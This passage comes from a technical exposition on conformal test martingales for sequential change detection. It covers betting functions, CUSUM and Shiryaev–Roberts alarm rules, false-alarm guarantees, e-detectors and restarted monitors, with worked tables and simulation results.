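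2. With a large nominal reference set, and leaving ties aside, the p-value of z is close to the share of nominal observations with a higher ratio, p = Q_0(L > L(z)).
3. Let f(p) be the level that L exceeds with probability p on nominal data.
4. Then f(p) = L(z). The gambler sees only a rank, yet the bet pays the likelihood ratio itself.

This bet is also the slope of the ROC curve. Suppose a detector flags every observation whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold l. As l varies, the ROC curve plots the share of post-change observations flagged against the share p of nominal observations flagged. If l falls slightly, the newly flagged observations all have ratios near l, so they add l times as much to the post-change share as to the nominal share. The slope at p is therefore l, which is f(p). The curve rises from 0 to 1, so its slope integrates to one, as a betting function must.

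The height of the curve at p is also the probability, after the change, of a p-value of at most p, because an observation has such a p-value exactly when its likelihood ratio is in the top fraction p of nominal ratios. The slope of the curve is the density ρ, and the derivation agrees with the Kelly rule.

For a Gaussian observation with standard deviation 1 whose mean moves from 0 to μ > 0, the likelihood ratio is exp(μz − μ²/2) and the p-value is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Solving for z gives

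f(p) = exp(μΦ⁻¹(1 − p) − μ²/2).

With μ = 1, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 6.2 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.61. The log-wealth grows on average by KL(Q_1 ‖ Q_0) = μ²/2 = 0.5 per observation, so the wealth passes 100 after about 9 observations. On the same shift, the crude power bet with ε = 0.5 has a growth rate of about 0.42 and needs about 11 observations. With μ = 0.2, the best bet has a growth rate of 0.02 and needs about 230 observations, while the power bet's log-wealth falls on average.

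With μ = 1, the best bet loses an average of 0.5 in log wealth per nominal step, more than twice as much as the power bet. It also needs a value for μ, which is seldom available. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman suggest averaging the wealth over a range of values of μ, just as the simple mixture averages it over exponents.

When the reference set keeps growing, the conformal wealth tracks the likelihood ratio less closely after the change. For binary observations, the same paper proves that the wealth keeps up with the likelihood ratio, to within a moderate factor, for on the order of √N_0 post-change observations, where N_0 is the number of nominal observations. With 10,000 nominal observations, this is on the order of 100 post-change observations.

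*Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (Vovk, 2021) simulates a stream of 10,000 binary digits in which the probability of a 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through. A conformal martingale built with full knowledge of the change ends at about 10^255.8. Vovk's practical alternative, which doesn't require this knowledge, keeps its money in a sleeping account and at each step moves 0.1% of what remains there into 9,801 accounts, each with its own two-level bet. It ends at 7.85 × 10^194, which is closer on the logarithmic scale to the optimum than to the simple jumper's result. When the change comes, the sleeping account still holds 0.7% of the starting money, which the strategy can then bet.

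### How the strategies compared on data

Fedorova and colleagues ran the simple mixture and the plug-in bet on two datasets in their original order: the postal digits and 6,435 small patches of satellite images. Both bets used the same p-values, computed with the nearest-neighbour ratio that Vovk used as the score for the digits.

| Stream | Final wealth, simple mixture | Final wealth, plug-in |
|---|---|---|
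| Postal digits | 2.0 × 10^10 | 3.9 × 10^8 |
| Satellite patches | 5.6 × 10^2 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| First 1,000 satellite patches | 0.013 | 3.74 × 10^15 |

On the digits, the best power bet was close to the true density, and the plug-in bet did slightly worse because of its flexibility. The satellite p-values had a second peak away from zero, where power bets lose. After 1,000 patches, the plug-in bet had found strong evidence against exchangeability, while the mixture had found none.

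Vovk used a different strategy to improve on the mixture's result on the digits. His figure for the simple mixture is 2.18 × 10^10, in line with the one in the table, and the improved strategy reached 4.71 × 10^18. It also used power bets, but it allowed the exponent to change over time and did not bet at some steps.

Final wealth is only a rough guide to speed, because much of it may accumulate long after an alarm. Volkhonskiy and colleagues measured the delay directly, on Gaussian noise whose mean shifts after 100 observations. They kept the log wealth from falling below zero and compared the bets at a 5% chance of an alarm before the change. These are the mean delays with a nearest-neighbour score:

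| Bet | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 below one half, 0.5 above | 33.5 | 6.9 |
| Density learned beforehand from an example change | 34.4 | 6.2 |
| Density of the last 100 p-values | 65.3 | 11.6 |
| Power bet averaged over ε at each step | 193.3 | 16.6 |
| CUSUM with both distributions known | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The two-level bet, which needs no tuning, did as well as a density learned from an example of the change. The moving density estimate was slower because it first has to collect p-values from after the change. The fourth row applies the same averaged function at every step, so unlike the simple mixture, it cannot shift money towards the exponent that is winning. Its poor result is therefore little evidence against the simple mixture, which keeps a separate account for each exponent.

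The Wine Quality data, which contain chemical measurements and quality ratings of white and red wines, can be used to compare the effect of the bet with that of the score. Vovk, Petej and colleagues trained models on white wines and then switched the stream to red ones. With the simple jumper and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 29 observations for a score based on the distance to the nearest training wine, 70 for the signed prediction error of a random forest, 222 for the absolute value of that error, and 720 for the absolute error of a support vector model.

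Hallberg Szabadváry kept the score fixed in a similar experiment and changed the bet. Adding the second-degree polynomial to the jumper cut the median delay from 86 observations to 83 at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of a million. In a separate run on the wines in their original order, using three degrees instead of one raised the final wealth from about 10^56 to 10^89. The three-degree bet also lost more on shuffled wines, ending near 10^−19 instead of 10^−8. So at ordinary thresholds, an engineer with a working two-sided bet has more to gain from a better score than from a more elaborate bet. The satellite patches show the risk of using a one-sided bet.

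### Trying out and running a bet

Engineers can estimate how fast a betting rule loses wealth on nominal data without collecting any. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds* notes that if the p-values are independent and uniform, the wealth of a rule that uses only past p-values has the same probability distribution whatever the nominal data distribution is. Engineers can therefore measure the loss by running the rule on independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Measuring how fast the rule gains wealth after a change requires p-values from recorded or simulated changes.

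The program should add up logarithms instead of multiplying factors, as Hallberg Szabadváry advises. With ε = 0.5, multiplying in double precision would typically round the wealth to zero after about 3,850 nominal frames, or a little over three minutes of video. The wealth would then stay at zero, and the monitor would never raise an alarm again.

Ready-made code exists for most of these strategies. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes the package nonconform. Version 1.0.2, from 2026, implements power bets, the simple mixture and the simple jumper, and can apply several alarm rules to each. Its list of martingales does not include plug-in bets. The package computes the p-values from scikit-learn detectors, PyOD detectors or the user's own detectors. Another Python package, online-cp, provides the Legendre jumpers from version 0.3.0.

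## Choosing the alarm rule and its threshold

Once the bets are fixed, the monitor produces a wealth value at every step, and an engineer has to decide what pattern of wealth should set off an alarm. The choice depends on the desired guarantee about false alarms. Let τ be the time of the first alarm, with τ = ∞ if there is none, and suppose that nothing changes. The probability of false alarm, PFA = P(τ < ∞), is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm. The average run length, ARL = E[τ], is the expected number of observations until the first alarm.

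### Two guarantees that exclude each other

No monitor can have both a PFA below 1 and a finite ARL. If the PFA is 5%, then 95% of nominal streams never set off an alarm. Their run length is infinite, so the average is infinite too. A finite ARL therefore means that a false alarm is certain eventually. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider the PFA appropriate when a false alarm is unacceptable, and the ARL when users can tolerate one now and then. For example, a PFA guarantee might suit a monitor that automatically shuts down a chemical plant, while an ARL guarantee might suit one that turns on a warning light on an operator's panel.

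Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that a PFA guarantee makes the expected detection delay infinite whenever the distributions before and after the change give probability zero to the same events. With some small probability, all the observations before the change look like observations from after it. The stream then looks as if it had followed the second distribution from the start, and on a stream that did, the guarantee gives the monitor a probability of at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm. Theorems about such monitors therefore bound the delay with high probability instead of on average.

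An ARL guarantee only weakly limits false alarms in the first hour of operation. A monitor that raises an alarm on the first frame half the time, and otherwise after 14.4 million frames, has an ARL of 7.2 million frames. An engineer who relies on the ARL also needs a limit on early false alarms.

### Three rules on one stream

Let S_n be the wealth after n observations, assumed to be always positive, and let c be a threshold above 1.

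- The wealth rule raises an alarm when S_n ≥ 1/α.
- The CUSUM rule raises an alarm when γ_n = max S_n/S_i ≥ c, where the maximum runs over i = 0, …, n − 1.
- The Shiryaev–Roberts rule raises an alarm when ψ_n = Σ S_n/S_i ≥ c, where the sum runs over the same values of i.

The ratio S_n/S_i is the capital at time n of a gambler who starts with 1 unit just after observation i. CUSUM takes the largest of these ratios over all starting times i, and Shiryaev–Roberts sums them.

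Rounding errors in very small wealth values also spoil these ratios. When Vovk and colleagues computed them from the stored wealth of the simple jumper, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic went wrong shortly before the 200,000th nominal observation. The remedy is to work with the latest payoff, b_n = S_n/S_{n−1}, and update each statistic from its previous value:

γ_n = b_n · max(γ_{n−1}, 1) and ψ_n = b_n · (ψ_{n−1} + 1), with γ_0 = ψ_0 = 0.

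The table applies the three rules to ten made-up p-values. The first five are typical of nominal data, and the last five are mostly small. The bet is 0.5/√p.

| n | p-value | Payoff b_n | Wealth S_n | CUSUM γ_n | Shiryaev–Roberts ψ_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 1.92 |
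| 5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.48 | 2.50 | 7.06 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.61 | 3.13 | 10.07 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 3.03 | 15.63 | 55.36 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 7.57 | 39.06 | 140.91 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 37.84 | 195.31 | 709.54 |

With a threshold of 20, Shiryaev–Roberts raises an alarm at observation 8, CUSUM at 9 and the wealth rule at 10. The wealth rule is last because the wealth fell by four fifths on the nominal p-values and had to grow back. CUSUM ignores that loss because it measures growth from the wealth's lowest point.

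The comparison is biased toward the two faster rules because a threshold of 20 gives them a weaker guarantee. It limits the wealth rule's PFA to 5%, but for the other two it ensures only an ARL of at least 20, which is one second of video.

### Why the ARL is at least the threshold

Vovk describes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic as the value of a portfolio. An investor starts with nothing, puts 1 unit of new money into the game before each observation, and never takes any out. Since the game is fair on nominal data,

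E[ψ_n | earlier p-values] = ψ_{n−1} + 1.

On average, then, the portfolio is worth exactly what the investor has paid in, which after n observations is n. The proof applies this at the time of the alarm:

1. Stop at the alarm time τ or at a fixed time m, whichever comes first, and write min(τ, m) for that moment. By the optional stopping theorem, the expected value of the portfolio then equals the expected amount paid in, E[min(τ, m)].
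2. If the alarm has come by time m, the portfolio is worth at least c. If not, it is worth at least 0. Hence c · P(τ ≤ m) ≤ E[min(τ, m)].
3. Let m grow. If an alarm is certain to come eventually, the left side tends to c and the right side to E[τ], so E[τ] ≥ c.
4. If an alarm is not certain to come, E[τ] is infinite and the bound holds anyway.

The bound also holds for CUSUM because the CUSUM statistic is the largest of the positive terms that the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic sums. At the same threshold, CUSUM therefore never raises an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does.

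Step 2 also limits early false alarms. Since min(τ, m) is at most m,

P(τ ≤ m) ≤ m/c.

This bound applies to the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, and also to CUSUM, because CUSUM never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts does. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove the same bound for their own versions of the two rules, which restart the bets at every possible changepoint. They also allow the deadline m to be random, as long as it depends only on the p-values seen so far. In that case, the bound is the expected deadline divided by c. The wealth rule has a stronger bound, because its chance of a false alarm by the deadline is at most 1/c for every m.

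Most monitors restart after an alarm. Vovk proves that for both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts the long-run number of false alarms per observation is then at most 1/c. A mean gap of at least c between alarms isn't enough to guarantee this, so the proof also has to use how the two rules work. In Vovk's counterexample, the kth gap is 1 with probability 1 − 1/k² and (c − 1)k² + 1 otherwise. Every gap has mean c, but the long gaps become so rare that from some point on there is an alarm at every step.

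### From an operating requirement to a threshold

Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm per 100 hours from a monitor that receives 20 observations a second. A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 20 = 7.2 million observations, so the ARL must be at least 7.2 million, and a threshold of c = 7.2 million guarantees this for either rule. The early-alarm bound then limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% in the first hour (72,000 observations) and 10% in the first ten hours. Over the full 100 hours the bound reaches 100%, so it gives no useful limit.

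This calculation assumes that the nominal observations are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not. A harmless road sign that stays in view for two seconds can produce 40 small p-values in a row, which the rules count as 40 separate pieces of evidence. On real video, a threshold of 7.2 million may therefore give false alarms much more often than once every 100 hours.

If missions have a known maximum length, the early-alarm bound can replace the ARL as the target. For a one-hour mission of 72,000 frames, setting c = 72,000/0.05 = 1.44 million keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. Unlike a separate test on every frame, this rule lets evidence from many frames build up to the threshold.

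A high threshold delays detection less than its size suggests, because evidence grows exponentially after a change. In the earlier fog example, the simple two-level bet gains 0.076 in log wealth per frame, so a statistic starting from 1 reaches 7.2 million in about 208 frames, or ten seconds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 30 frames. These figures assume that the p-values stay as small as they were just after the change.

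### Setting the threshold by simulation

Running the bet and the alarm rule on uniform random numbers measures how far the true ARL exceeds the guaranteed one, as well as the loss of wealth on nominal data. Vovk and colleagues did this for the simple jumper with a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 1 million. The average time to a false alarm over 100,000 simulated streams was 1.125 million steps. The excess over 1 million comes from overshoot, since the statistic usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

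The bound is therefore nearly exact for Shiryaev–Roberts, but individual run lengths vary widely. Half of the simulated streams had a false alarm within 0.781 million steps, and a quarter within 0.320 million. If the same proportions hold at a threshold of 7.2 million, half of the monitors with a nominal 100 hours between false alarms would have their first false alarm within about 78 hours, and a quarter within 32.

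The bound is very loose for CUSUM. With a threshold of 400,000, only 820 of 100,000 simulated streams had a false alarm within a million steps. The 99.9% confidence interval for the probability is 0.73% to 0.92%, all below 1%. To guarantee a probability of at most 1% from the bound m/c, an engineer would need a threshold of 100 million, 250 times as high. At the simulated rate, false alarms would come about 120 million observations apart on average, 300 times the guaranteed minimum. The bound is probably loose because the jumper's wealth changes slowly, so hundreds of neighbouring joining times have nearly the same evidence. CUSUM counts only the best of these times, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts counts them all.

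So comparing the rules at equal thresholds is unfair. On the wine data, where the change came after 1,000 nominal observations, CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 and Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 1 million were about as fast as the wealth rule with a threshold of 100. With the signed error of a random forest, their median delays were 68, 64 and 70 observations, respectively. Such an early change suits the wealth rule, because wealth tends to fall while the data are nominal. Over a million nominal steps, the jumper's median wealth fell to 10^−1720, and no realistic change would raise it from there to 100 in useful time.

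The threshold can also rise with time. A constant CUSUM threshold of 400,000 requires as much evidence for a change at observation 2,000 as at observation 900,000, although there has been far less opportunity for a false alarm by the earlier point. Vovk and colleagues therefore tried a threshold of 4n at observation n. Of 100,000 simulated nominal streams, 793 crossed it within a million steps, so it also keeps the chance of a false alarm over that period below 1%. It is lower than the constant threshold for the first 100,000 observations. For roughly the first 900, the plain wealth rule with a threshold of 100 is even easier to satisfy. Their proposed scheme can use each rule in the period where it works best.

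The scheme runs three monitors, each with a model trained on a different two thirds of the data, and acts when two of them raise an alarm. If each monitor has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of monitors that raise one is at most 0.03. The chance that two or more do so is at most half of that, or 1.5%, however dependent the monitors are.

In 2024, Vovk and colleagues connected conformal thresholds with those of classical CUSUM, which multiplies likelihood ratios and requires the user to know the distribution Q_0 before the change and Q_1 after it. They proved that when the conformal gambler uses the best bet for this pair, the wealth on nominal data has exactly the same probability distribution as the classical product of likelihood ratios. Two facts suffice:

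1. In both procedures, the payoffs at different steps are independent on nominal data. For the classical one this is because the observations are independent, and for the conformal one because the p-values are.
2. The best bet turns a p-value back into the likelihood ratio at that rank, so a uniform p-value produces a number with the same distribution as the likelihood ratio of an observation from Q_0.

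Because the two wealth processes have the same distribution, the two CUSUM rules have the same false-alarm behaviour at every threshold, and so do the two Shiryaev–Roberts rules. To set the threshold, an engineer can use the accurate approximations statisticians have developed since the 1970s for cases such as a shift in a Gaussian mean, or run simulations.

The conformal version keeps this behaviour even if the engineer is wrong about Q_0. Classical CUSUM with a threshold computed for Gaussian noise may raise far too many false alarms if the noise has heavier tails. The conformal rule assumes only that nominal observations are independent and come from the same distribution, so a wrong guess about Q_0 or Q_1 affects only the detection delay. The theorem does not bound that delay because it covers nominal data alone.

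### E-detectors

The proof for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule hardly uses the p-values. It needs only a statistic whose expected value when the monitor stops is no more than the expected stopping time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, turn this into a definition. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution that counts as nominal. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches c, then M_τ is at least c at the alarm, so c ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]. Saha and Ramdas add that every e-detector satisfies the early-alarm bound m/c as well.

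To build an e-detector, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every observation. An e-process is a nonnegative evidence process whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time under the null hypothesis, so every test martingale is an example. The sum of the e-processes is a Shiryaev–Roberts-type e-detector, and their maximum is a CUSUM-type one. Giving the e-processes starting weights that sum to at most 1 yields a PFA guarantee instead, with a delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the changepoint. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an engineer who is unsure what kind of change to expect can average detectors designed for different kinds.

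The main gain is freedom in defining what counts as nominal. The observations need not be exchangeable or even have the same distribution. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from the 2010–11 to 2017–18 seasons. They count as nominal any sequence of games with an average margin of at most −1, and assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points in either direction. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the e-detector raises an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The margins vary from season to season in both mean and spread, so a test of exchangeability could raise an alarm over an unimportant change.

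In return, the user must specify in advance which distributions are nominal and construct an e-process for them. This is easy for an average margin, but for camera images from a car it is hard to specify more than that their distribution should not change. A conformal test martingale requires no such description. It also fits the framework, because its CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics are e-detectors for stopping rules that depend only on the p-values.

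Setting the threshold by simulation is also harder with e-detectors. Conformal p-values have one known distribution on all exchangeable data, while an e-detector may have to allow for nominal distributions that drift in unknown ways. The guaranteed threshold c is then often the only defensible choice, and Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form, which never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM form at the same threshold. They illustrate how conservative CUSUM can be with a gambler who never bets, which keeps every e-process at 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic then equals n and reaches c when n does, while the CUSUM statistic stays at 1 forever.

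### Conformal e-testing

Ranking and betting can also be merged into one step. *Conformal e-prediction for change detection* (Vovk, 2020) replaces the p-value with a conformal e-value, a nonnegative number scaled so that the e-values of the whole group average 1. A simple choice divides the new observation's score by the average score of all observations so far, including the new one. With the nine reconstruction errors from the earlier example and a tenth error of 0.60, the average is 0.289 and the e-value is 0.60/0.289 ≈ 2.08. This multiplies the wealth by 2.08 without a rank, random number or betting function.

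The simplification weakens the guarantee. Each e-value has mean 1 on nominal data, but not necessarily given the earlier e-values, so the running product is not a martingale and Ville's inequality does not apply to it. Vovk instead reads the stream backwards from a distant endpoint, which makes the running product a martingale, and derives reversed versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. The reversed CUSUM raises an alarm when the product of e-values since the last alarm reaches c. For both versions he proves that the frequency of false alarms is at most 1/c in the limit of an infinitely long stream, but he gives no bound for any finite time.

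The gambler also cannot adapt the bets to recent results, because the e-value at each step must not depend on the order of the past observations. Averaging several strategies is safe for martingales but not here.

Vovk and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 simulations using ordinary CUSUM statistics. When a Gaussian mean rose from 0 to 0.2 after 1,000 observations, the curves were almost identical. They then tuned both methods to detect a jump in the probability of a 1 from 0.1 to 0.9 and ran them on 100 nominal binary observations. The conformal martingale behaved like the likelihood ratio, as the theorem requires, but the product of e-values visibly did not. A threshold simulated for the likelihood ratio would therefore be unreliable for the e-value version. The e-value version does avoid random numbers, but this is a small gain by comparison for a monitor that has to meet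 a stated false-alarm rate, because the effect of randomisation tends to average out over many observations.

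## Keeping the delay short when the change comes late

A betting monitor's wealth shrinks while nothing is wrong, and after a change it must recover before the monitor can raise an alarm. With the power bet at ε = 0.5, log wealth falls by an average of 0.193 per nominal observation. After 1,000 nominal observations it is around −193, a wealth of about 10^−84. Suppose a fault then makes every p-value 0.01. Each one multiplies the wealth by 5, adding 1.61 to log wealth, so the monitor needs about 122 of them to reach a threshold of 20, while a monitor started when the fault began would need two.

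Most faults give weaker evidence. If the mean of a Gaussian score rises by one standard deviation, the same bet gains about 0.42 in log wealth per observation. Each nominal observation before the change then adds 0.193/0.42 = 0.46 observations to the delay. After an hour of nominal driving, the car would have to drive in the changed conditions for about 28 minutes before the alarm, even if the p-values stayed as small as they were at first.

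### How bad the delay can get

The delay can grow in proportion to the changepoint T even with the best possible bet, as an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas shows. The observations are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change. Afterward their density is proportional to e^x, which makes large values more common. Large observations get large p-values, and the betting function equals the post-change density.

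This bet loses 0.041 in log wealth per nominal observation. The most it can gain from one observation is 0.459, when the p-value is 1. Even if every p-value after the change were 1, the gambler would need 0.041/0.459 ≈ 0.09 post-change observations for every nominal one to recover the loss. If no alarm comes before the change, the probability that the delay exceeds cT therefore tends to 1 for every c below 0.09.

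The typical delay is much longer, because the bet adds only about 0.041 to the log wealth per observation after the change. If the reference set contained only nominal data, the monitor would need roughly as many observations after the change as before it. In the example the reference set grows, so post-change data enter it and the p-values drift back towards uniformity. On average, the log wealth is −0.041T when the change comes, rises to about −0.026T, and then falls again, so this monitor will probably never raise an alarm for a late change.

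Dividing the money among several bets helps only if some of them are very mild. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas again find a delay proportional to T with two fixed bets, even when one of them is the best for the change. They find a shorter delay for mixtures that include bets arbitrarily close to not betting. At r observations after the change, the log wealth of such a mixture is at least of order r²/T, because a bet of strength r/T has lost little before the change and gained a little after it. The mixture crosses a fixed threshold once r is somewhat larger than √(T ln T), which is about 3,700 for a change after a million observations.

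### Why CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can still be slow

The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules use the ratios S_n/S_i, in which all losses before time i cancel. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct two cases in which the delay of both rules grows at least in proportion to the square root of the average run length (ARL).

In one case, the density of the observations changes from 1 everywhere to 1/2 + 3u(1 − u), so values near the middle become more common. The gambler uses the bet f(p) = p + 1/2, which pays more for larger p-values. The average p-value stays at one half after the change, so the average payoff stays at 1 and the log wealth keeps falling, by about 0.036 per observation instead of 0.045. Restarting cancels the old losses, but even an account opened at the moment of the change loses money. The remedy is a different bet, such as the second-degree polynomial that pays more for p-values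 near the middle.

The square root appears in this result because the proof places the changepoint at the square root of the ARL. The proof then shows that an alarm is unlikely within a fixed fraction of that time. This gives a lower bound on the delay, but the actual delay may be far longer because the statistic behaves much the same after the change as before it.

In the other case, the gambler does have the right bet. The wealth is a mixture of two accounts, a good one that makes the best bet for the change and a bad one that bets mildly in the wrong direction. On nominal data, the good account loses 0.041 in log wealth per observation and the bad one only 0.010. After 1,000 nominal observations, the good account typically holds about 4 × 10^−14 times as much money as the bad one. The ratio S_n/S_i rescales the wealth at time i to one unit, but nearly all of that unit is in the bad account.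 Even with a purely nominal reference set, the good account would need about 340 post-change observations just to catch up.

The simple jumper limits this problem by moving money between its accounts at every step. Each account enters every bet with at least 1/300 of the total, so switching to the right bet costs at most ln 300 ≈ 5.7 in log wealth.

### Opening a new account at every observation

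The remedy of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas is to restart the whole mixture at every possible changepoint, with its original division of the money:

1. Fix a sequence of nonnegative weights w_1, w_2, … before monitoring starts.
2. Just before observation k, open a new account with w_k units of money. Divide the money among the bets f_θ in fixed proportions π_θ, whatever the earlier p-values were.
3. Let every account run by itself. At time t, the account opened at k is worth w_k M_{k,t}, where M_{k,t} = Σ_θ π_θ · f_θ(p_k) · … · f_θ(p_t).
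4. Compute either the sum of all accounts, R_t = Σ w_k M_{k,t}, or the value of the richest one, Z_t = max w_k M_{k,t}, with k running from 1 to t.
5. Raise an alarm when the chosen statistic reaches a threshold b.

The weights determine which false-alarm guarantee holds. If they sum to at most 1, a gambler can start with a single unit and set aside w_k for each future account. The total value of the open accounts and the money still set aside is then a martingale that starts at no more than 1, so by Ville's inequality a threshold of b = 1/α keeps the PFA at or below α. If every weight is 1, the gambler adds a new unit at each step, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts portfolio, and the ARL is at least b. Both guarantees also hold if the alarm is based on the largest account instead of the sum, because the largest account never exceeds the sum.

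The restart is legitimate because it uses fresh money. A monitor that simply reset its wealth to 1 whenever the wealth fell too low would lose its guarantee on the probability of false alarm (PFA). Each reset would give the wealth another chance to reach the threshold, so with enough resets a false alarm would be almost certain.

For PFA control the default weights are

w_k = 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k).

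Neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, so the weights add to exactly 1. They shrink like 1/(k (ln k)²), which is only slightly faster than 1/k. The account opened at observation 1,001 starts with 0.000021 units and must grow by a factor of about 960,000 to reach 20. This is far less growth than the ordinary wealth needed in the opening example, where it started from 10^−84. With p-values of 0.01 and the same power bet, the new account reaches 20 in 9 observations instead of 122. With unit weights and a threshold of 10,000, it takes 6.

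### What false-alarm control costs in delay

The delay follows from the account that opens just after the change. It starts with w_{T+1} and has to reach b. With the best bet, its log wealth grows by KL(P_1 ‖ P_0) per observation, where P_0 and P_1 are the distributions before and after the change. The delay is therefore about

ln(b / w_{T+1}) / KL.

With unit weights and a guaranteed ARL of γ, the estimated delay is ln γ / KL, whenever the change comes. With the default PFA weights, it is about (ln(1/α) + ln T + 2 ln ln T) / KL. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove corresponding upper bounds for late changes. For any number A above 1/KL, the probability that the alarm comes at most A(ln T + 2 ln ln T) observations after the change tends to 1 as T grows. This bound omits ln(1/α) because the constant becomes negligible for large T. For the ARL version, the bound is A ln γ observations, provided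 T is large compared with ln γ. A false alarm before the change also becomes unlikely if T is small compared with γ.

The theorems apply to the version that learns its score from earlier ranks, starting from a base score that loses no information, so they do not require knowing either distribution.

The table gives first-order approximations to the delay, in observations, when the distribution of a Gaussian observation shifts from N(0,1) to N(1.2,1). The KL divergence is 1.2²/2 = 0.72. The approximations assume the best possible bet and a large nominal reference set, and they ignore chance variation and overshoot.

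| Guarantee and rule | Change after 1,000 | Change after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ARL of 10,000, restarted | 13 | – |
| ARL of 7.2 million, restarted | 22 | 22 |
| PFA of 5%, restarted, ln(T/α)/KL | 14 | 23 |
| PFA of 5%, restarted, with the exact default weights | 19 | 31 |
| PFA of 5%, ordinary wealth rule | 1,004 | 1,000,004 |

The first row has no entry for the later change because a monitor with a threshold of 10,000 would probably have raised a false alarm long before the millionth observation. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10/0.72 ≈ 3 observations to the delay under either guarantee. The ordinary wealth rule is slow because this bet loses as much per observation before the change as it gains per observation after it.

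The delays of 14 and 23 equal those of an ARL monitor with threshold T/α, the threshold for a mission of known length T, because ln T + ln(1/α) = ln(T/α). Not knowing when the mission will end increases the delay from 14 to 19, or from 23 to 31.

Saha and Ramdas find the same extra delay of order ln T in a different family of detectors, and note that it hardly matters when ln T is small compared with ln(1/α). For a PFA of one in a billion, ln(1/α) is 20.7, and a change after 1,000 observations adds only 6.9, ignoring smaller terms. For a PFA of 5%, ln(1/α) is only 3.0, so the larger part of the delay for the same change comes from T.

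Weights proportional to k^−1.1 may suit a real monitor better than the default weights. Their theoretical constant is worse, 1.1/KL instead of 1/KL, but they would cut the table's two restarted PFA delays with exact weights from 19 to 18 and from 31 to 29. The default weights give shorter delays again only for changes after about 10^25 observations, which is longer than any monitor will run.

### In what sense no monitor can be faster

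Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove matching lower bounds. Suppose a monitor has a PFA of at most α, and the change comes between observations N/2 and N. That stretch splits into about N/(2r) windows of r observations each. On nominal data, the chances of an alarm in each window add up to at most α, so at least one window has a chance of at most about 2rα/N.

If the change comes at the start of that window, the r post-change observations have a likelihood ratio of about e^(r·KL), so the change can raise the chance of an alarm in the window by at most roughly this factor. That chance is then at most about 2rα · e^(r·KL)/N, which stays close to zero unless r is nearly ln N/KL. A monitor that detects reliably throughout the stretch therefore needs a window of about ln N/KL observations.

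With an ARL guarantee, replacing α in the argument with the early-alarm bound m/γ gives ln γ/KL. The comparison has to include this bound because an ARL guarantee alone allows many early alarms.

These lower bounds hold even for monitors that are given both distributions. The restarted conformal monitor is given neither, yet for each fixed pair of distributions, the ratio of its delay to the lower bound tends to 1 as the change comes later. This makes it optimal to first order, but terms that grow more slowly can still matter. When T is a million observations, 2 ln ln T is 5.3, which adds seven observations to the delay in the Gaussian example. The published settings for the learned score are also impractical.

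Under an ARL guarantee, a monitor with a threshold of γ might never raise an alarm on some streams, which would make its average delay infinite. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore keep a share ρ of every account out of the betting. With unit weights, the idle money alone reaches γ after γ/ρ observations and forces an alarm. Setting ρ to 10% lowers log wealth by ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, which adds a fraction of one observation to the delay in the Gaussian example.

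All of this concerns changes that come late. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for a fixed changepoint and any nominal distribution, every monitor with a PFA of at most α detects some changes with a probability barely above α. If the change is small and only ten nominal observations precede it, the whole stream looks almost exactly like one that followed the new distribution from the start. Waiting longer adds post-change data but no nominal data to compare it with.

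### What the simulations found

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated a shift from N(0,1) to N(1.2,1) with a PFA of 5%. For each changepoint T, they ran 50 streams up to observation 6T. Both monitors used the power bet with ε = 0.15. The restarted monitor used the largest of its weighted martingales, with the kth weight proportional to k^−1.1.

| Changepoint T | Ordinary wealth rule: changes detected | Restarted: changes detected | Restarted: median delay |
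|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | more than 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

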